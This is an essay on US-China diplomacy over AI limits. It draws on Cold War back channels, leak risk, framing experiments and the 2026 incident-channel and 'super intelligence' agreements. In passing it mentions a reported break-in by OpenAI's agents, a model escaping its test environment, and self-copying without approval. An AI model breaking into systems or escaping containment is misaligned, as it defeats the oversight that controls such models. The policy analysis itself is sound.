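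Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, had urged Kennedy to consider a trade. In December 1962 a magazine article quoted an unnamed official as saying that "Adlai wanted a Munich", a reference to the 1938 agreement that appeased Hitler by giving him part of Czechoslovakia. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) cites evidence that Kennedy, who had secretly made the trade himself, pencilled the line into the draft.

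The cover-up also misled people who studied the crisis for lessons. About two weeks after the crisis ended, a Pentagon office that knew nothing of the deal credited the outcome to the threat of military action. Kennedy's aides kept denying the deal for a quarter of a century. Theodore Sorensen, who edited Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir, admitted in 1989 that he had removed an explicit reference to the deal.

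Lyndon Johnson, then vice president, was not told about the private offer. Leslie Gelb, who worked on policy planning at the Pentagon under President Johnson, told Bernard Gwertzman in *Lessons From the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the myth of a Soviet surrender made it harder for later presidents to compromise. In an interview with WNYC Studios, he connected the myth with the belief that the United States could not compromise with North Vietnam. No one can say whether Johnson would have acted differently if he had known, and Hanoi had its own reasons for refusing to talk.

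Kennedy was a strong leader who made a concession, but because he hid it, the public record made it look as if such leaders never do. A president who made a secret bargain over AI would avoid some criticism, but the next president might face more as a result.

### Kissinger's channel

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union began in 1969 and soon stalled. The Soviet Union wanted a treaty limiting only anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which are meant to shoot down incoming warheads. The United States also wanted to limit offensive missiles, because the Soviet Union was building them faster.

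On 9 January 1971 Kissinger went to the Soviet embassy and told Dobrynin that the United States would accept an ABM agreement if a freeze on offensive missiles came with it. University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control* says that he and Nixon used this private channel to break the impasse and bypass the normal interagency process. They did not tell senior national security officials about the talks. On 20 May the two governments announced that they would concentrate on an ABM agreement and agree on certain measures to limit offensive weapons alongside it.

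Nixon could hardly have made the January offer publicly. It gave up the demand for a full treaty on offensive weapons, so hawks could have accused him of retreating. It also offered to trade away the American ABM programme, which already had weak support in Congress. Legislators who learned of this might have cut its funding, leaving Nixon with less to offer. The Soviet government had to make a concession too, by accepting that the deal would include offensive weapons, and privacy let it do so without a public argument over who had moved first.

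This speed caused problems for the official negotiators. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Kissinger told Dobrynin on 11 May that "apparently our channel is not working properly". The head of the Soviet delegation in Vienna had begun accepting the main lines of Kissinger's proposal in talks with his American counterpart, Gerard Smith, who had never heard of it. According to the National Security Archive, Kissinger also told Dobrynin what to say and not to say to the American secretary of state. When Smith finally learned of the arrangement, he advised warning the British and Japanese governments before the announcement. His *Memorandum of Conversation* predicts that NATO's council would react badly to the procedure.

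Leaving out the specialists also affected the terms. Kissinger had not made clear whether the freeze covered missiles on submarines, and the two sides needed another year to settle it. The 1972 agreement allowed the Soviet Union 950 submarine launchers and the United States 710, which gave Senate hawks a grievance, though nearly all of them voted for the agreement. Kissinger, in his *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, credits the channel with the SALT breakthrough, the Berlin access agreement and the Moscow summit. He is not a neutral judge, but the deadlock had lasted over a year and ended within five months of his offer.

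A private channel on AI would need at least one person who understood how companies train models. A political adviser could easily agree to a cap on "training" without noticing that it left out the later stages in which a finished model improves through practice.

### If the offer leaks

In October 1971, Nixon told Kissinger that "everything always comes out!" and that they could not make a secret deal that sold out Taiwan, according to a tape quoted in the Taipei Times (2023).

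The rival will judge a leader's offer whether it is public or private, so the choice depends on how much the offer could harm the leader's standing with everyone else. A private offer does less harm on average if the chance of a leak multiplied by the harm from a leak is less than the harm from a public offer. If a leak would do twice as much harm as a public offer, the private offer is better when the chance of a leak is under 50%. If a leak would do five times as much harm, the chance must be under 20%.

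A leaked offer is worse than a public one because the audience also learns that it was concealed. In November 1986 a Lebanese magazine revealed that the Reagan administration had secretly sold weapons to Iran, partly to win the release of American hostages, after telling other countries not to. Reagan's approval in one poll fell from 67% to 46% within a month, despite his reputation as a hawk. The information came from an Iranian faction that opposed the dealings, so even a leader who trusts a negotiating partner has to worry about that partner's opponents.

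### Scientists and former officials

Governments can also learn about each other through unofficial meetings, which diplomats call Track II. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing began a series of these meetings on AI and national security in 2019. Participants have included retired generals and former diplomats, and in 2024 they published a joint glossary of AI terms. This is a modest result, but governments need to agree on what a term means before they can agree to limit what it describes.

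The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had held two unannounced meetings with Chinese experts in Geneva in 2023, with the knowledge of officials on both sides. A separate series of meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together senior scientists and publishes what they agree on. In Beijing in March 2024, Western and Chinese participants, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, proposed red lines that no AI system should cross. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval and assistance.

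Such meetings let each side try out an idea and disown it afterwards. An American scientist could ask whether Chinese laboratories would accept a device that reports only how much computing was used in training. The scientist could also ask whether lifting chip controls is a condition for talks or only an opening demand. If the answers raised Washington's estimate of the chance that China would accept an offer from 10% to 30%, the government could tolerate three times as much harm to its image and still find an official offer worthwhile.

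The weakness of these meetings is that nobody can be sure whom a participant speaks for. In late 1962 Khrushchev came to believe, from informal conversations between American and Soviet officials and scientists, that Washington would accept two or three inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban. He persuaded his ministers to agree to three, but Washington then asked for eight to ten. Private talks are supposed to prevent embarrassment, but this misunderstanding caused it, and Khrushchev told the American editor Norman Cousins that he had been made to look foolish.

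### Why a secret AI limit would be hard to keep

The Kennedy brothers could keep their promise by ordering soldiers to remove government missiles and giving another reason for the removal. An American president who secretly agreed to limit AI training would need private companies to cancel or shrink their most important projects, and the companies' executives, engineers, chip suppliers and investors would notice.

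If each person who knows a secret has an independent 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, a secret shared by nine people has a 91% chance of lasting the year. If 500 people know, the chance is below 1%. The real chance of keeping such a secret may be lower, since hundreds of AI researchers have publicly asked for the means to slow down and would have little reason to hide that somebody had found a way to do so.

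The law would also make it hard to keep a limit secret. A company selling shares to the public must disclose facts that matter to investors, and a ceiling on its main product would plainly matter to them. Companies that agreed among themselves to keep such a ceiling quiet would face the antitrust dangers that Felstead describes, and the secrecy would be further evidence against them. They would have to tell outside evaluators such as METR, or the evaluators would work it out. Since 1972, American law has required presidents to send international agreements to Congress, although they may send sensitive ones in confidence.

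Even a well-kept secret would cause trouble inside the government. *Costly Concealment* (2022) argues that a state creates difficulties for itself when it makes hostile policy behind a friendly front. Hiding restraint behind talk of winning should cause similar difficulties, because officials who took the talk seriously would keep approving data centres and pressing companies to move faster. China could hide a limit more easily, since its companies have less freedom to object, but that would make Washington more suspicious of what it could not see.

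It would be more practical to negotiate in private and announce the limit once both sides had agreed, as Nixon and the Soviet leaders did in May 1971. Washington and Beijing could start with the official dialogue on AI that they had by November 2026. Some promises could stay private for longer. Washington might tell Beijing that it would ease certain chip controls a few months after a limit took effect, then present the change as a routine revision, much as Kennedy did with the Jupiter missiles. But Beijing would have to rely on an unwritten promise from an administration that has publicly vowed to keep its lead, and members of Congress who favour the controls would certainly ask why they were being eased.

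## How the proposal is described

When two governments negotiate a limit in private, they eventually have to name it and justify it in public. In October 1962 President Kennedy called his blockade of Cuba a "quarantine" because a blockade can count as an act of war. The navy's orders would have been the same under either name. Political scientists have measured how much some public reasons help a leader who backs down in a crisis. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of the descriptions that politicians now use for AI, so the case for those descriptions rests on history and on the events of autumn 2026.

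### Reasons that survey respondents accept

In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz asked Americans to judge a fictional president who had threatened to use force against an invader and then backed down. They varied the president's party, how other politicians reacted, and whether he cited new information as his reason. That explanation greatly reduced disapproval, while his party made little difference. Levy and colleagues later found similar results.

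A president who had vowed to win the AI race could use this excuse by pointing to the July break-in by OpenAI's agents and saying that circumstances had changed since his vow. If 60% of the people who would otherwise have objected accepted the excuse, the 22-point penalty that Levy and colleagues measured would fall to about nine points. If only 20% did, it would still be nearly 18. President Trump would find the excuse harder to use than most presidents would, because he called the danger a hoax after the break-in became public. He would need to cite newer evidence or a danger he had not already dismissed.

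Most experiments on audience costs compare a president who carries out a threat with one who does nothing, but real leaders often take some other action instead. Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Backing Up, Not Backing Down* (2019) tested this third option and found that Americans punished a president less for replacing the promised action with another than for simply backing down.

For AI, this suggests announcing a limit together with another measure that serves the original promise. A president who had promised to stay ahead of China could cap the largest training runs and, in the same speech, announce funding for better defences against the theft of model weights. A president who announced only the cap would look like the one who did nothing. The choice of the second measure matters, though, because more money for military AI could undo the limit.

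For the experiment in *Can China Back Down?* (2018), Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston asked Chinese respondents about a fictional crisis over the islands in the East China Sea that China and Japan both claim. In the scenario, the Chinese government chose not to use force, and the researchers varied the reason. Respondents objected less when the government said that China was a peaceful nation, accepted mediation by the United Nations, pointed to the economic harm a war would do, or turned to economic sanctions instead. This suggests that nationalism does not make compromise impossible for Beijing. The result for UN mediation also fits China's current practice of directing questions about AI safety to the UN.

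The leaders in these experiments were backing down from a confrontation, so the results apply best to a government that has promised to win the AI race and now wants to qualify that promise. They apply less well to a leader who has made no such promise and is making a first offer. A crisis also ends within weeks, while a limit on AI could last for years, so the new information would become dated and opponents would have time to dispute it. In a real debate, the president's explanation would also compete with those of David Sacks and Mike Johnson.

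I would therefore trust the experiments on direction more than on size.

### Hotlines and collisions

The United States and the Soviet Union usually dealt with the risk of accidents before they agreed to limits. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev sometimes took hours to arrive. On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct teletype link, and they signed the partial test ban about six weeks later. In June 1967, when Israel attacked the American ship *Liberty* during the Six-Day War, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that American aircraft flying towards the ship were only going to investigate.

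In September 1971 the two governments signed an agreement, which grew out of the SALT talks, to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. Each promised to maintain its safeguards against unauthorized use, to notify the other at once of an unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation, and to give notice of certain missile launches. They agreed to the first limits on missiles eight months later.

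The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972, the day before Nixon and Brezhnev signed the SALT agreements. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing one another at close range, and in 1967 an American destroyer had collided with Soviet ships in the Sea of Japan. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at its ships. It did not limit how many ships either navy could have.

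A government can propose such rules without suggesting that it is losing, because the winning side also wants to avoid collisions that could sink its ships. If strong governments propose hotlines as often as weak ones do, a rival can't tell from a proposal whether the government making it is strong or weak. The rules don't change the balance of forces, so hawks can't complain that their country is giving up a lead, and each side can follow the rules without much trust in the other's intentions.

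However, some of the risk to a government's image moves from proposing the channel to using it. A government that reports an AI incident admits that its own model got out of control. Suppose the admission would do 2 points of harm, and being caught hiding the incident would do 10. Reporting is then the better choice only if the chance of being caught is above 20%.

The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the April 1986 Chernobyl explosion until Swedish instruments picked up the radiation. Five months later, countries including the United States and the Soviet Union adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. Radiation crosses borders, so countries can rarely hide a nuclear accident for long. A model that escapes its test environment but stays on its developer's servers would be much easier to hide.

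Some Chinese strategists argue that crisis channels make the United States bolder, as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed, because American ships and aircraft can come closer to China at less risk. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. So Beijing has sometimes seen accident prevention as a concession, and a channel is of little use if one side won't answer it.

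### From a shipping scare to a summit

Asia Times (2026) reports that after news of planned AI talks between the United States and China emerged on 21 July, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for them because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries. Merely asking to discuss risks therefore looked weak, at least to commentators who had reasons to see it that way, but their government still attended the talks.

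A mistake about a Chinese ship may have helped. On 18 September CNN reported that earlier in the year, during the conflict with Iran, an American military analyst had used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship, which led to a false report that it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst found the intelligence was baseless. Wang Zhiyuan, a Chinese blogger who retells the story on the site Huxiu, notes that trade negotiators met two days after CNN's report. Neither government has connected the two events, and the talks had been planned since July, so the timing proves little. But the story shows how an AI error could start a confrontation that neither side wanted.

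At the negotiations in New York on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next day that the two sides had kept chip export controls out of the talks and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal. According to 凤凰网, however, Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had already agreed on an incident line.

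*China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. Trade negotiators meet regularly, and each side expects the other to ask for things, so a request about AI made there looks less like a sign of weakness.

Xi Jinping arrived in Washington three days later. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs. Trump had rejected a slowdown ten days before the meeting, and he now said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He still agreed to a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents.

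### Two texts of one agreement

The White House published its account late on Friday 25 September, and China's foreign ministry followed on Saturday. The American wording below comes from *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and the Chinese wording comes from the ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

| Subject | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
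|---|---|---|
| The technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one | Agree to establish one |
| What counts as an incident | Not defined | Not defined |
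| Any limit on development | None | None |

The two texts are so close that the officials must have worked from a common draft. The conspicuous difference is that the Chinese text never uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use that term, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

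Each government could therefore describe the agreement in its own words. Trump could show that a foreign leader had adopted his term, while Beijing could avoid appearing to have done so. The American name is confusing because the administration uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, while researchers normally use it for AI far more capable than people. A reader could mistake the dialogue for talks about whether to build such systems.

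The Chinese text also places the agreement in a different context. It opens by describing a relationship of "strategic stability" based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". The AI item is seventh of eight, after drug enforcement and before the lease of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. There is little in the text to suggest that either China or the United States retreated.

The two governments soon disagreed about where the dialogue might lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). When a reporter asked whether the dialogue was enough for governing AI globally, the Chinese foreign ministry said that the UN should be the main channel (Xinhua, 2026, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental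 dialogue*). Both positions were compatible with an agreement to exchange views.

The agreement was also modest. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the working-level contacts were important. The summit shows that Trump would accept talks about AI risk when they were described in a way that did not challenge the AI race. Because the agreement didn't require him to give anything up, it can't show that a better description would have persuaded him to accept a slowdown.

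### The White House Accord

Four days after Xi left Washington, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Trump also signed an executive order that day telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence". According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the order did not change the legal definition of AI.

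*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that, under the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Outside auditors are a kind of guardrail, and Trump had dismissed guardrails two weeks earlier. But the companies had volunteered and he had presided over the signing, so he could treat the arrangement as his own achievement. He would not slow the companies down but did something else about the risk, which looks rather like the substitution in Lin-Greenberg's experiment.

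The accord binds only American companies, and Johnson objected that a moratorium would do the same. But its deadlines concern who oversees the companies and how they manage themselves. An auditor who found a serious fault could delay a model if the company chose to act on the finding. A company that passed every audit could still speed up.

### What November produced

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the coming leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command.

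Chinese sources described a different agenda. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites people close to the Chinese negotiators as saying that time had been short in September and that details would wait for November. The article calls for the two sides to agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents each must report, how quickly, and what happens if one fails to. It also calls for more countries to have a voice. These reporting rules would go well beyond the September text, which committed nobody to report anything.

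On 17 November the governments had still not announced a date or said who would staff the incident channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

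Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced the main result on television the next day, saying the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as insisting that this had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he said American laboratories needed to keep their lead. The Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips four days earlier.

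The understanding is broader than the one Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

It is less clear whether the AI dialogue itself met. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as set for that month and gave no outcome. The two governments do not appear to have announced a separate session or any result from one. Officials may have merged the round into the leaders' meeting, held it quietly or delayed it. The public record for November therefore contains an understanding about weapons, but no definition of an incident and no exchange of testing methods.

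### Four descriptions and who likes them

Politicians and executives now describe cooperation on AI mainly as preventing accidents, keeping a lead, keeping control over machines, or treating the two powers fairly. The table gives a rough judgement of how each description sounds in the two capitals.

| Description | In Washington | In Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing accidents | Gives up no lead; Trump has accepted it | Acceptable, if Washington does not decide alone what an accident is |
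| Keeping a lead | The best answer to the charge of surrender | Confirms the suspicion of containment |
| Control over machines | Easy to support, except for people who call the danger a hoax | Xi uses it himself |
| Fairness between powers | Can sound like global governance | The official Chinese position |

An American president would be most tempted to describe the limit as a way to keep a lead, because the promise to win then becomes a reason for the limit. But Beijing would hear that description too. After the summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi defined fairness as, among other things, "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026).

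Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plainly described limit has a 40% chance of getting through Congress and a 30% chance that Beijing accepts it. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 12%. Describing the limit as a way to stay ahead might raise the chance in Congress to 60% and halve the chance in Beijing to 15%. The overall chance would then fall to 9%, although the president's advisers would see only the improvement in Congress.

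Fairness has the reverse problem and is also ambiguous. Suppose the United States has 900 units of computing power and China has 100, roughly the ratio that Parrack estimates. If each gives up a fifth, they have 720 and 80, and the American advantage is still nine to one. If both accept a ceiling of 300, the advantage shrinks to three to one. Either rule is fair by some ordinary standard. Both governments like the word, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) has it in the title. That makes it useful for opening a conversation, but negotiators would still have to choose between the two rules.

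Human control over machines seems to me the most promising way to describe an actual limit. It presents the technology as the source of danger, so neither government has to say that it fears the other. It suits both the Chinese Communist Party, which worries about anything it cannot control, and American voters who want someone to be responsible. OpenAI also used it in the title of its November proposal for limits, *People must remain in control of the future*. Trump is harder to persuade, but he did accept human control of weapons.

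Proposals described as keeping humans in control can differ greatly in how much they restrict AI. A general who approves a strike recommended by a machine has kept a human involved, even if he had only ten seconds to decide. A rule that no laboratory may train a model it cannot reliably shut down would also keep humans in control, but it might stop the most valuable training runs.

Accident prevention is the safest description for governments, but a company that uses it comes close to telling customers and investors that its product is faulty. OpenAI's training pauses already looked more like repairs than restraint. A company that wants rivals to copy a delay would do better to describe it as a waiting period that any careful developer would observe.

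### When the word goes, does the limit go too?

Someone who wants AI development to slow down could find all of this alarming, because the easiest way for a politician to avoid the word "limit" is to propose no limits. Officials removed everything that might make them look weak, leaving a promise to talk, an undefined channel and a statement about military decisions.

This objection has some historical support. After signing the Incidents at Sea Agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union kept enlarging their nuclear arsenals, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration set out to build a 600-ship navy. Safer encounters made the rivalry easier to tolerate, which, by the Chinese argument about seat belts, could even prolong it. A government that can cite an AI hotline may feel less pressure to slow AI development.

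A new name does not always change the work an institution does. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety", which it disliked. CAISI continued to test models, including Chinese models, and in 2026 it estimated how far behind those models were.

Accident prevention can also involve real restraint. In March 2019, after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners had crashed within five months, China's aviation regulator ordered the country's airlines to stop flying the model. The United States followed two days later and kept this valuable American product grounded for about 20 months, at great expense to Boeing. Critics accused the American regulator of acting too slowly, and hardly anyone thought grounding a dangerous aircraft showed a lack of resolve.

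An AI incident channel could work in a similar way if an alert had consequences. The country reporting a serious loss of control would suspend the model involved until investigators found the cause, and the other country would check its own models for the same fault. Neither would have to propose a general slowdown. The rule would still miss dangers that give no warning, and governments would be tempted to define "serious" so narrowly that nothing qualified. Having to suspend a model would also give countries more reason to hide incidents. Yuyuan Tantian's questions about which incidents to report, how fast, and with what penalty for failing to report therefore matter more than whether the two governments call the technology AI or SI.
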